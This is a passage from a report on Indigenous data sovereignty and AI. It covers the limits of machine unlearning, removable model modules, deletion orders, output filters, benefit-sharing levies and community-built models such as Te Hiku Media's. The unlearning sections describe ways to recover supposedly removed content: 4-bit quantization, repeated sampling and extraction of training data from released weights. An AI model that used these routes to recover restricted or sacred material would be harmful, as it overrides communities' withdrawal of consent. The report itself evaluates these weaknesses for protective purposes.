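NPO removed most of Qwen's direct recall but left about two-thirds of its score on indirect questions. Llama forgot more, but only because the methods damaged it generally. After NPO, it scored almost as low on the control questions as on the material it was supposed to forget. A model that responded to NPO as Qwen did might no longer describe a ceremony when a user names it, but still describe it when the user mentions the season, place and participants.

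Compressing a model can also bring back material it has unlearned. People who download a model often compress it to run on a laptop or phone by storing each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16. Unlearning tends to change the weights slightly, and coarse rounding can cancel the change. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on a Llama model and found that 8-bit compression was harmless but 4-bit compression restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit. None of the seven combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also focuses on 4-bit compression because 8-bit results are close to the uncompressed model's.

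Many tests also look only at the model's single most likely answer. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that real users get varied answers and can ask again. If a model reveals a restricted passage in 2% of its answers, a test that checks one answer will probably miss it, but someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks exposed information that models had supposedly unlearned.

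Unlearning benchmarks are quite unlike a people withdrawing its language. TOFU, one of the most widely used, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers teach them to a model and then try to remove some. They can check the result against a reference model that never learned the removed material, as *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) does in an audit of 398 unlearned models. No such reference exists for a commercial foundation model, because making one would require the full retraining that the developer wanted to avoid. Two other benchmarks cover Harry Potter books and news articles (MUSE) and hazardous knowledge (WMDP), according to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026).

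In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise the reliance on invented facts, recently added by fine-tuning, to test unlearning. They built a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, using real knowledge from pretraining, and its results challenged conclusions from earlier benchmarks. Unlearning methods are also hard to compare because researchers do not test each new method on every benchmark (*OpenUnlearning*, 2025).

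For a language, it is unclear what a model should forget. New Zealand English contains many Māori words, and Māori is closely related to Hawaiian and Tahitian. Making a model forget Māori thoroughly would probably also make it worse at New Zealand English, Hawaiian and Tahitian. The developer could protect Hawaiian by putting Hawaiian recordings in the retain set, but then it would need permission from Hawaiians.

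On this evidence, a community should not accept approximate unlearning as proof that its data are gone. It may be useful as a temporary way to make a particular text harder to extract, especially if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and agrees to repeated tests.

### What outsiders have written

Even a perfect method removes only the influence of the documents in the forget set. Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy singers in 1890 and published an article on their folklore the same year. If a developer trained a model on the recordings and the article, then retrained it without the recordings, the model could still describe some of the songs and stories, but it would be relying on a visitor's account instead of the singers' own voices.

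A people that withdraws its material has to decide whether it objects to the use of particular documents or to the model containing any information about a subject. Requests about documents are much easier to carry out and check. A developer can search its files for a dictionary, remove it and show an auditor the result. To remove a subject, the developer would have to find every ethnography, news report and forum post that mentions it, and would delete scholarship and journalism that the people may have no right to suppress.

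Withdrawing documents seems the better aim for most material, although communities should know that the model will then depend more on what others have written about them. Restricted ceremonial knowledge is an exception, because a community may reasonably want a model not to describe a secret rite, no matter who published the description. Retraining without the community's own files would not achieve that.

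### Modules that a developer can switch off

Shi and colleagues built FlexOlmo, an experimental language model, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. It keeps each dataset's contribution in a separate part of the model. The team first trained an ordinary language model with seven billion weights on public web text. Each data owner then copies this model and adds a second module beside the original one. The owner trains the new module on its own computers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Because all the modules learn to work with the same public model, they can also work with each other.

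The developer then joins the modules. A component called a router compares each piece of text with a numerical description of each module's data and sends the text to the modules that fit best. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its module and the matching entry in the router. This needs no retraining, and nothing the module learned remains in the combined model.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea with seven datasets standing in for private ones, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. When they removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. Approximate unlearning has struggled to remove data with so little effect on unrelated tasks.

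FlexOlmo's modular design lowers performance somewhat and requires a good deal of computing power. A smaller version with four modules averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A conventional model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing power, scored 51.5. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo, and therefore half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3. A version of FlexOlmo with three active modules needed 2.5 times as much computation for each answer as an ordinary model with seven billion weights, though it also scored higher.

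FlexOlmo fits the OCAP principle of possession better than most designs, because a First Nation could train a module without handing over recordings or text. But the First Nation would hand over the module's weights, and outsiders can sometimes extract training data from those. Shi and colleagues gave the model the opening words of 10,000 documents from their mathematics dataset and had it continue each one ten times. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, and the mathematics model on its own reproduced 1.6%. Shi and colleagues recommend extra privacy protection during training for sensitive data.

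The risk could be higher for a small language. Each owner in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Te Hiku Media's 1,000 hours of Māori speech would come to about nine million words at 150 words a minute. A developer would have to repeat such a small collection many times or train a much smaller module, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise its data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately repeated a small dataset 100 times in training, they could extract 60% of it from the model.

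Switching off a module also doesn't change the public part of the model, whose training text comes from Common Crawl. If a crawler had already copied a nation's website, the model could still repeat the nation's stories after the nation withdrew its module. The design is therefore most useful to communities that have kept their material off the open web and want to contribute it with the option to withdraw it later.

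### Downloaded copies and later models

The Allen Institute put FlexOlmo's weights online. As with Whisper, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using a module after its owner withdraws it. A developer can ask download sites to remove a model and can tell users why. Companies with lawyers may then stop using it, but people who have fine-tuned it for their own product have a strong reason not to.

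A model's training data can also affect later models, because developers often train one model on the output of another. They call this distillation when the aim is to copy the first model's abilities. OpenAI trained the large-v3 version of Whisper, released in 2023, on four million hours of audio transcribed by the previous version and another million hours of audio from the web. If OpenAI now deleted every Māori recording from its original collection, any Māori transcripts that the older model had produced would remain in the newer training set, and their quality would still depend partly on the deleted recordings.

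A developer who wants withdrawal to reach these later models has to keep records from the start. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to attach detailed origin tags to training data, so that a later deletion request reaches every version of a model derived from that data. This could work inside one company but works much less well across companies, since someone who collects a chatbot's answers to train a rival model receives no tags with them and may be hiding what they are doing.

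### When a regulator orders deletion

A regulator can force a company to delete a model, but a community usually cannot unless a contract provides for it. Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. In 2022 the Commission obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

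Orders to delete models matter because they take away what the company gained from the data. If it only had to delete the files, it could copy the data, train a model on it, and keep the model when someone complained. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors over its library of pirated books required it to destroy the pirated files but not to delete any models.

European regulators have similar powers over personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, advised that regulators could order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, where necessary, the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, so a regulator is unlikely to have a general language model destroyed over one community's recordings. Such a model depends on billions of documents and may have hundreds of millions of users, whereas Everalbum's models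 did one job and depended on the photos in question.

Both American cases also relied on promises to customers or on children's privacy. A developer that scrapes a people's language may not have deceived any consumer or collected any child's data. Lawmakers could let Indigenous data authorities apply for deletion orders and let regulators choose a less drastic remedy than destroying the model. A regulator might order the company to leave the material out of its next pretraining run, prove this to an auditor and retire the old model by a fixed date. AI companies replace their main models often enough that this would usually be reasonable.

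### Output filters

Until a new model is ready, a company can check the old one's answers and block those that contain the disputed material. It can add such a filter in days, without changing the weights. Filters work best when software can easily detect the material to block. For example, a company that sells synthetic voices could stop offering a language at a community's request.

Secret or sacred knowledge is much harder to filter. The company has to know what to look for, so the community might have to reveal the words of a restricted song to protect them. It could instead supply digital fingerprints, which match exact passages without disclosing them, but a translation or paraphrase would get through. Chen and colleagues report a similar limit in filters for personal information, which reduce direct leaks but cannot stop a model from revealing facts by inference. A filter can also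 be too broad. If it blocks every answer that mentions a ceremony by name, a young member of the community can't use the model to find out whom to ask about it.

A filter leaves the material in the model's weights, and the company can switch the filter off as easily as it switched it on. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can leave the filter out. A community that accepts a filter should therefore get a date in writing by which the company will stop using the model.

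## Sharing the benefits of trained models

A community that cannot get its data out of a model may still want a share of the earnings from it. Benefit-sharing, the first of the CARE principles, means returning part of the money or other gains from a resource to the people who provided it. It cannot replace consent, but small language offices need the money. How much they receive depends heavily on how the scheme is designed.

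### Four ways to pay

| Design | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per use | The developer, or the company that runs the model | Whoever the payer recognises as the owner of each item | Copying an item, training on it or drawing on it for an answer |
| Negotiated licence | The developer that signs | The community body that signs | The signature, then any dates or sales targets in the contract |
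| Levy | Every company above a certain size in the industry | A fund, which divides the money among communities by a formula | Revenue or profit, whether or not anyone can show which data a company used |
| Benefits in kind | The developer, or a government | Community institutions, and members who get jobs or training | A contract, or a condition of access to the data |

Payment per use, which sounds the fairest, works only if the payer knows whose data it used. Site owners can already charge crawlers through firms like TollBit, but if a people's songs are on a museum's website, the museum collects the fee.

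A negotiated licence is the only one of the four that depends on the community agreeing. Prices for other material vary widely. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book for a three-year training licence and kept the same amount for itself, while News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. A small people has much less to bargain with than a newspaper group. If a language has 5,000 speakers and a company expects to make $10 a year from each of them, it has no commercial reason to pay more than $50,000 a year. It will offer less if it can get data in the language elsewhere, for example from Bible recordings. Communities that share a language can also undercut one another, so they would do better to bargain together.

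A levy avoids the problem of tracing data, because a company owes money just for being in the business. But it has the weakest connection to consent, since the company pays the same amount whether the communities welcomed the training or objected to it.

Benefits in kind include computing time, training, jobs and ownership of the finished model. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reports that research funders' eligibility rules often exclude Indigenous peoples, who therefore continue to depend on outside organisations that profit from their knowledge. A single payment would not change this dependence, but a community with its own trained staff and computing power would depend less on those organisations.

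Garrido-Merchán describes several institutions that could hold the benefits of trained models collectively. In a data trust, a trustee manages pooled data and has a legal duty to act in the contributors' interests. Members own a data cooperative, as they would a credit union. Governments in the United States and Europe also run shared computing programmes for researchers, and could reserve some of the computing time for Indigenous institutions.

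Companies can easily overstate the value of what they give in kind. A cloud provider may value donated computing time at its list price, although spare capacity costs it far less. The recipient may also find it hard to move its work to another provider. Transcription jobs usually end when the developer has its transcripts. A community that accepts this kind of payment should have a contract that states the number of computing hours, how long the jobs will last and who keeps the model.

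### Why payment by volume fails

The easiest way to divide money among contributors is by how much data each supplied. Suppose developers set aside $1 billion for everyone whose text is in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, and one community's corpus has 10 million tokens. Its payment is

$1,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ $667

Ten million tokens, about as much text as a hundred books, is a lot for a small language. But $667 would barely cover a lawyer's fee for reviewing the agreement, or give 5,000 people 13 cents each. The pool would have to be $150 billion for the community to receive $100,000.

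The formula would still be flawed if the pool were larger. If the developer added another 15 trillion tokens of English, the community's payment would halve to $333, although its text would be just as useful for learning its language. The formula also pays the same for a conversation between two of a language's last fluent speakers as for celebrity gossip of the same length. A website full of bad machine translations could earn more than a carefully edited dictionary because it is longer. A people that withholds its ceremonial songs also gets less than one that shares everything.

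The way software cuts text into tokens also distorts payments based on token counts. Tokenisers usually split words in unfamiliar languages into more pieces than English words, so a story might earn more in translation only because the software handles the language poorly.

### Measuring what data contribute

A better rule would pay for the difference a dataset makes. The standard measure is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort. For contributor i, it is

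φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n contributors, S is any group of them that leaves out contributor i, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. The second bracket is the value added by including i's data. The first bracket weights that value by the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if the contributors join in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average value a contributor's data add over every possible order of joining.

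A hypothetical speech service would earn $90,000 a year if its developer trained it on an English collection, $10,000 on a Māori collection, and $120,000 on both. The Māori data add $30,000 if they come second and $10,000 if they come first. The Māori collection's Shapley value is the average, $20,000, and the English collection gets the other $100,000. Payment by volume would give the Māori collection only about $240 if Māori made up the same fraction of the audio as in Whisper's training set.

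Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with a particular set of reasonable properties. The shares add up to the total, contributors who add the same amount get the same share, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. These properties produce an awkward result when data has been copied. Suppose a scraper offers a duplicate of the Māori collection as a separate dataset. Each copy then adds nothing when the other has joined first, so the original's value falls from $20,000 to $8,333, and the scraper gets $8,333 as well. The formula does not determine whose recordings they were, so someone has to establish that separately and remove the duplicate.

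The calculation also takes a lot of computing. An exact answer requires training a separate model for every possible combination of contributors. With 20 contributors there are 1,048,576 combinations. With 5,000, the number of combinations has more than 1,500 digits. Researchers can estimate the result by adding contributors in a random sample of orders, but 100 orders of 20 contributors could still take up to 2,000 training runs. They can use small models to save money, although a small model may not benefit from a language as a large one does.

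Even an exact calculation that required no computing would depend on what v measures, so whoever chooses that measure largely decides who gets paid. If v is the model's average score on mostly English tests, a Māori collection may be worth almost nothing. If the collection slightly worsens the model's English, its value may even be negative, which taken literally would mean that the community owes the developer money. If v is accuracy in Māori, the same collection might be worth more than all the other training data combined.

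No test of a model's performance would measure a recording's cultural worth. Three minutes of a funeral song may not change a model's error rate at, all even if the people who sing it value it above every other recording they have. The Shapley value also does not count the harm done if the wrong people hear the song. The idea is still useful on a smaller scale in negotiations. If a developer says that a community's recordings add little, the community can ask to see results from two small models, one trained with the recordings and one without.

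### What biology has tried

Governments have spent more than thirty years on a similar problem with plants, animals and microbes. Under the 2010 Nagoya Protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a company that wants to study another country's genetic resources must get that country's prior informed consent, where its law requires this, and agree on terms for sharing the benefits. If Indigenous peoples hold traditional knowledge associated with the resource, governments must take measures to ensure that users get those peoples' consent or involvement and agree on terms with them. These requirements go well beyond the WIPO treaty's duty to disclose a source. The United States has not joined either the protocol or the convention.

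South Africa used its biodiversity law to get the makers of rooibos, a herbal tea, to pay the San and Khoi peoples for their knowledge of the plant. Both peoples knew the plant long before anyone sold it, and in 2010 the San asked for a share of the benefits. The industry disputed their claim to the knowledge, but a study for the government supported it. Under an agreement announced in 2019, tea processors pay 1.5% of the price farmers receive for the raw tea. San and Khoi trusts share the money, and rooibos-farming communities are included on the Khoi side. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000.

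The parties negotiated a rate, so nobody had to calculate how much of a tea bag's value came from San knowledge. What the levy is charged on matters as much as the rate. A levy on raw tea excludes most of the value that brands and shops add later, just as a levy on dataset sales would exclude what a company earns from a chatbot.

Collecting the money was practical because a few processors handle most of the crop and the law requires a permit. Genetic sequences are much harder to control. Once a laboratory posts a sequence in a public database, a company can download it without requesting the plant or signing anything, just as a crawler can copy a recording without asking the singer.

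In 2024 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund. Its founding decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), asks companies that use sequence data to pay an indicative 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. This applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases don't have to pay. A company that pays gets a certificate that it has met its obligations under the scheme for the year.

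At least half of the money should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities themselves identify, but only "where appropriate" and subject to national law. The money may pass through governments. Under the decision, databases should follow both CARE and FAIR, and record the use of traditional knowledge when appropriate.

The fund opened in February 2025, and Mongabay's *Indigenous leaders optimistic after resumed U.N. biodiversity conference in Rome* (2025) described a possible flow of hundreds of millions of dollars a year to communities. By the end of 2025, the fund had received a total of $1,000, from the British company TierraViva AI, and had distributed none of it, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026). It had also earned $7 in interest and paid $10 in fees.

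*Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that two more companies had contributed by 20 October 2026, bringing the fund's total to $7,085, and that others had pledged $3,571. The fund's designers had mentioned a possible $1 billion a year. The $7,085 is about 1% of the first rooibos payment, which came from one plant in one country.

The main reason is that payment is voluntary. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, said a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. A policy adviser at another organisation knew of no country with a law to encourage payments. Companies also wanted assurances about how the fund would spend their money, and that national authorities would accept the certificates so they would not pay twice. The drug industry also objects to the fund's design. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken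 the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reported that the industry's international federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

Governments discussed the fund again at COP17, their October 2026 summit in Yerevan. One dispute, set out in the COP17 President's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, was whether companies should pay on total revenue or could choose to count only products that use sequence data. The second option would bring back the tracing problem that a levy is meant to avoid. Before the summit, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity welcomed the proposed text in *Digital Sequence Information on genetic resources* (2026), but asked for safeguards because parts of the text left out elements of the 2024 decision.

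The summit's president then submitted a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, which kept the indicative rates. Under the draft, the fund could make payments before the next summit, in 2028, only if it had collected $150 million. Half of the money would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, with 90% of that half reserved for those in developing countries and 10% for those in developed ones. At that split, all those in developed countries, including the Māori, the Sámi and First Nations, would share $354 of the $7,085 collected so far. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that countries approved all the major texts.

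### How far the comparison with training data goes

People can copy both genetic sequences and training data without using them up, researchers value free access to both, and the largest profits go to companies with the equipment to process huge collections. With both, it is often impossible to tell which item led to which product. These similarities are a good argument for a levy on AI companies, at least for material they have already scraped and cannot trace. The Cali Fund's list of sectors includes AI, but only for services related to genetic sequences, so a chatbot company would owe it nothing for training on an Indigenous people's stories.

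A levy at the Cali rate of 0.1% of revenue would raise $200 million a year from AI companies with combined revenues of $200 billion. If half were divided equally among 5,000 Indigenous peoples, each people would receive $20,000 a year. That is thirty times the $667 from payment by volume, but still less than one salary in many countries. The levy would have to be on revenue, because a developer that spent more than it earned would owe nothing under a 1% levy on profit.

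The comparison is weaker on legal authority. International law recognises that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, so a government can demand a permit before a company takes a plant. No state or people has a similarly recognised power over the use of a language. The Nagoya Protocol covers traditional knowledge only when it is associated with genetic resources, which leaves out songs and histories.

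It is also harder to say who deserves the money. The San and Khoi could show that they had known the uses of one plant. A language model's training data come from hundreds of millions of people, including journalists, programmers and forum users, who could fairly ask why half of a levy should go to Indigenous peoples. Indigenous peoples contributed too little of the text to justify that share by volume. A better justification is that outsiders took much of the Indigenous material without consent from peoples with a recognised right to control their heritage, and that small languages need money that the market will not provide. These reasons support a dedicated share but do not determine its size, and half seems generous for a general levy on AI.

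A speech or translation model can take work from a community's own translators and spread many mistakes in its language, whereas a medicine based on a plant's genetic sequence rarely competes with the people who looked after the plant. A fair payment for a model might therefore have to cover harm as well as a share of the gains.

Some Indigenous and environmental groups would object even to a well-funded levy if it replaced permission. At the end of the Yerevan summit, the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, said in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the sequence-data scheme must not become another way to extract and commercialise genetic resources without prior informed consent. A company could similarly misuse an AI levy by treating its receipt as permission to scrape for another year. The levy's rules should therefore state that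 payment does not replace consent.

### Who could claim from the Anthropic settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its library of pirated books, the largest payment so far to people whose work an AI developer copied. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. At that rate, a hundred books would earn $300,000, while the same amount of text would earn $667 from the billion-dollar pool.

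The difference comes from American law, which lets courts award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, so Anthropic risked losing far more at trial. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, so the $3,000 was compensation for piracy, not for the training. The agreement also gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

A book qualified only if Anthropic had downloaded it from either of two pirate libraries and it had an ISBN or the Amazon equivalent. Its copyright also had to be registered in the United States within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The money went to whoever owned the right to reproduce the book, usually the author and the publisher.

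An Indigenous novelist or historian could therefore claim if their publisher had registered the book in time, and so could a deceased author's heirs. A tribal council or tribal press could claim for a dictionary if it owned the copyright and had registered it. But if a linguist had published a collection of stories that twelve elders told her, and shared the copyright with a university press, she and the press would typically get about $1,500 each, while the elders and their people would get nothing. A community also could not claim for recordings, websites, unregistered schoolbooks or unwritten songs. The rules favor people who publish through the American book trade, which many Indigenous storytellers have never done.

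### Does payment turn guardianship into a sale?

Some people object to all of these designs for putting a price on something that nobody should sell. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, teaches that information is a living taonga, or treasure, with its own life force and ancestry. On this view, as under kaitiakitanga, a guardian who holds a song for ancestors and descendants has no right to sell it.

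Payment can also distort consent. Once a developer has named a sum, a refusal may look like bargaining. A council that cannot afford a language teacher may agree to terms it would otherwise reject, and consent given under that pressure is hardly free.

One reply is that guardians can accept money without selling anything. Trustees of land may lease a field and spend the rent on looking after the rest, as long as they can end the lease and the land stays in the trust. A licence that expires, forbids some uses and pays for language teaching is similar, but only until the developer releases the model's weights.

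Another argument is that refusing money does not stop companies from making it. Craig also warns that if Māori keep giving data to big technology companies, the value will go offshore and the companies will sell Māori knowledge back to Māori. She argues that data people still hold should stay in Māori hands. Payment for data that companies have already taken is closer to compensation for a loss than to the price of a sale, and accepting it does not mean approving of what happened.

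The objection seems right about sacred and restricted material, which a people should be able to exclude before anyone mentions money. It is less convincing for news broadcasts or language lessons that a community would gladly share on fair terms. A people can protect itself by deciding whether to allow a use before it hears an offer, and by having different members negotiate the price. A levy can also help, but only if peoples that refuse to let developers use their data still receive their share, because otherwise it becomes another payment for consenting.

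## Models built and governed by Indigenous communities

If Māori keep control of their data, as Craig recommends, they can also train their own models. Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster whose staff objected to Whisper, has made the best-documented attempt. It has built a speech recogniser from recordings it controls, and its staff have published a detailed account of how they decide whether a new version is good enough to release.

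### How Te Hiku Media collected its recordings

Te Hiku Media belongs collectively to five iwi in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ. Harley's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025) recounts that by 2017 the broadcaster's staff had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku Media decided to automate it.

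To get recordings with matching text, Te Hiku first invited elders to the station to read phrases aloud. It needed far more speech than they could provide, including from children and second-language learners, so it ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings totaling 310 hours, or about seven minutes per person, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022).

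Contributors knew who was asking and what the recordings were for. Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the audio and told speakers they would still own it. But the speakers came from all over New Zealand, and only the five northern iwi own Te Hiku. A speaker from Waikato could decide for herself whether to take part, but her iwi had no formal say in what Te Hiku did with the recording.

The campaign supplied only a small part of what Te Hiku eventually used. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that Te Hiku also had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, but does not break down the larger figure or explain what each speaker had agreed to. Someone who gave a radio interview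 in the 1990s presumably agreed to a broadcast and had never heard of machine learning. The case for consent to use the archive therefore rests mainly on the five iwi and their elders, which satisfies the collective part of the standard better than the individual part.

Language specialists transcribe and check each recording before it goes into a training set. They can remove offensive material and withhold knowledge that is not open to everyone. Te Hiku trains its models on eight Nvidia chips in its own building.

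Over the same period, the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% on a set of Māori sentences that Te Hiku had prepared for testing. The improvement cannot be attributed to the extra data alone, because the engineers also replaced the model's original design with a newer one. The 10% is not comparable with Whisper's 38.5%, which comes from a different test.

The New Zealand government paid for much of this work. Its business ministry granted Te Hiku Media NZ$13 million for Papa Reo over seven years from 2020, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. That is less than NZ$2 million a year, and the funding ends in about 2027.

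### Why Te Hiku held back a more accurate version

In interviews, the recogniser often left out the second speaker's words, then resumed transcribing when the first speaker returned. Language specialists compiled an hour of radio news to test for this fault. The engineers created more training examples by joining recordings of different speakers, and the next version had a lower error rate.

The specialists then read its transcripts and found a new mistake. Most Māori speakers pronounce "wh" roughly as "f", but in Te Taitokerau, the northern region, native speakers commonly pronounce it as "h". They say *hakarongo*, but the word is still spelled *whakarongo* ("to listen"). Earlier versions had transcribed this pronunciation correctly, but the new one did so inconsistently and turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

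An average error rate can hide such a problem. Suppose two of every hundred test words contain a northern "h", and a new version starts misspelling both but corrects three other words. The error rate falls by one percentage point, even though the new version is much worse for northern speakers.

Te Hiku did not release the new version, because one of its new errors made the speakers' dialect look like nonsense. Leoni and colleagues explain that the broadcaster is responsible to the five northern iwi, and that how the model represents them matters more than a lower error rate. The team was willing to accept another new error, in which the model confused the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical in the sentences concerned.

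The engineers suspected that the trouble came from 930 hours of English they had added to make the model bilingual. English usually spells an "h" sound with "h", as in "happy", so the extra examples may have weakened the link between the northern pronunciation and "wh". They added about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings with many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the spelling and lowered the error rate further. Leoni and colleagues do not report the effect of each addition, so it is unclear how much the 90 hours contributed.

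Te Hiku's owners are northern speakers themselves. An outside company could hire northern speakers to run the same check, but it would have to know that the dialect mattered and be willing to delay a product for a small group of customers.

The published accuracy has not changed much since. In May 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum still gave the figures NVIDIA had reported earlier, 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. Te Hiku has been working on more languages instead. Its recording project now includes Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori, according to the ITU. Harley reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wants smaller communities to build their own tools on the Papa Reo platform. Jones also hopes for a network of small Indigenous-owned computing centres that run on renewable energy.

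Alternatives to Te Hiku's recogniser have improved. For *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, researchers at the University of Waikato tested Whisper large-v3 on Māori recordings and found the results good enough that they did not attempt fine-tuning. The paper's summary reports 96% accuracy on Māori speech, but the paper shows only sample transcripts, does not explain where the figure comes from and reports no test of dialects. Still, someone who only wants a usable Māori transcript may no longer need Te Hiku's recogniser. The better reasons to choose it are control over the recordings and its handling of northern speech.

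### A voice that belongs to three iwi

Te Hiku has also made a synthetic voice with a northern accent. *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, a University of Waikato project proposal, raised the question of what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted their own synthetic voice. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the university, and his master's student Kingsley Eng set out to build one.

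They recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher. She read passages from books, then a list of sentences and words, some very rare, that Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist, had prepared. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, whereas developers often recommend hundreds of hours.

To work with so little, Eng first converted the text into symbols for its sounds, so that the model didn't have to learn some of the pronunciation rules from examples. Vowel length changes the meaning of words in Māori: *keke* is a cake, *kēkē* an armpit and *kekē* a creak. Eng adapted the Māori rules in eSpeak NG, a free text-to-speech program, and compared three open-source voice systems. The best was Piper, which can run offline on an ordinary computer.

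The resulting voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, according to IEEE Spectrum. For synthetic speech, this is usually the share of words that a recogniser or listener gets wrong when transcribing the output, so it doesn't show that the voice is more accurate than Te Hiku's recogniser. In another test, 68 fluent speakers tried to tell real recordings from synthetic ones. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A few of Katipa's relatives who took part were also fooled.

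Google paid for part of the work with an unconditional gift, according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). Keegan says this let the team pay Katipa fairly. He also thinks Māori cannot rely on a large foreign company to save their language, and he is not releasing the voice publicly. In May 2026 he was discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa.

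Keegan says the voice is Katipa's under ordinary intellectual property rules. From a Māori perspective, it belongs to the collective, because she received it from her ancestors and looks after it for her grandchildren. The proposed arrangement respects both claims, but the three iwi will have to decide what happens if they disagree about a use, or if Katipa objects to one they approve. They will also need money. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated web hosting and computing power for one year.

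The university expected the voice to be ready within a couple of months of September 2025, but it was still in testing the following February, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026). By July, Google Maps had a new AI voice for Māori place names, but it offers only a generic voice, as Te Ao Māori News reports in *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026). A company can use a generic voice to correct mispronounced names nationwide, but children in Waikato won't hear their own dialect.

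### The Sámi AI Lab

The Sámi AI Lab is a research group at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences in Guovdageaidnu, Norway, and at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. Its main public tool is Ábo, a web service that transcribes spoken Sámi and translates it as the user talks. The lab wants Sámi speakers to be able to use their language without switching to Norwegian or another majority language. Maren Nystad Storslett of the Sámi Parliament told the July 2026 United Nations panel that the lab had built vital tools despite limited funding. The lab has not published an error rate for Ábo on its website, so the service is hard to compare with Te Hiku's.

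The lab's other projects are at an earlier stage. One is a benchmark of how well language models handle Northern Sámi and Sámi culture. Another would help clinicians who don't speak Sámi give cognitive and mental health tests in the language. Such tests need comparison scores from Sámi speakers, because norms based on Norwegian speakers could make a healthy child appear to have a problem.

The lab has also trained image models to depict *gákti*, traditional Sámi clothing that varies by region, and *duodji*, Sámi handcraft. Unlike Te Hiku, it publishes datasets and models under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, according to its Hugging Face page. A Sámi institution is entitled to prefer openness, but the lab is not the Sámi Parliament and does not speak for every community whose clothing its models can depict. It cites its place in an Indigenous-led university as the basis of its authority,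 which is a stronger claim than any foreign company could make but is not the same as a decision by the people of Ullsfjord about images of their *gákti*.

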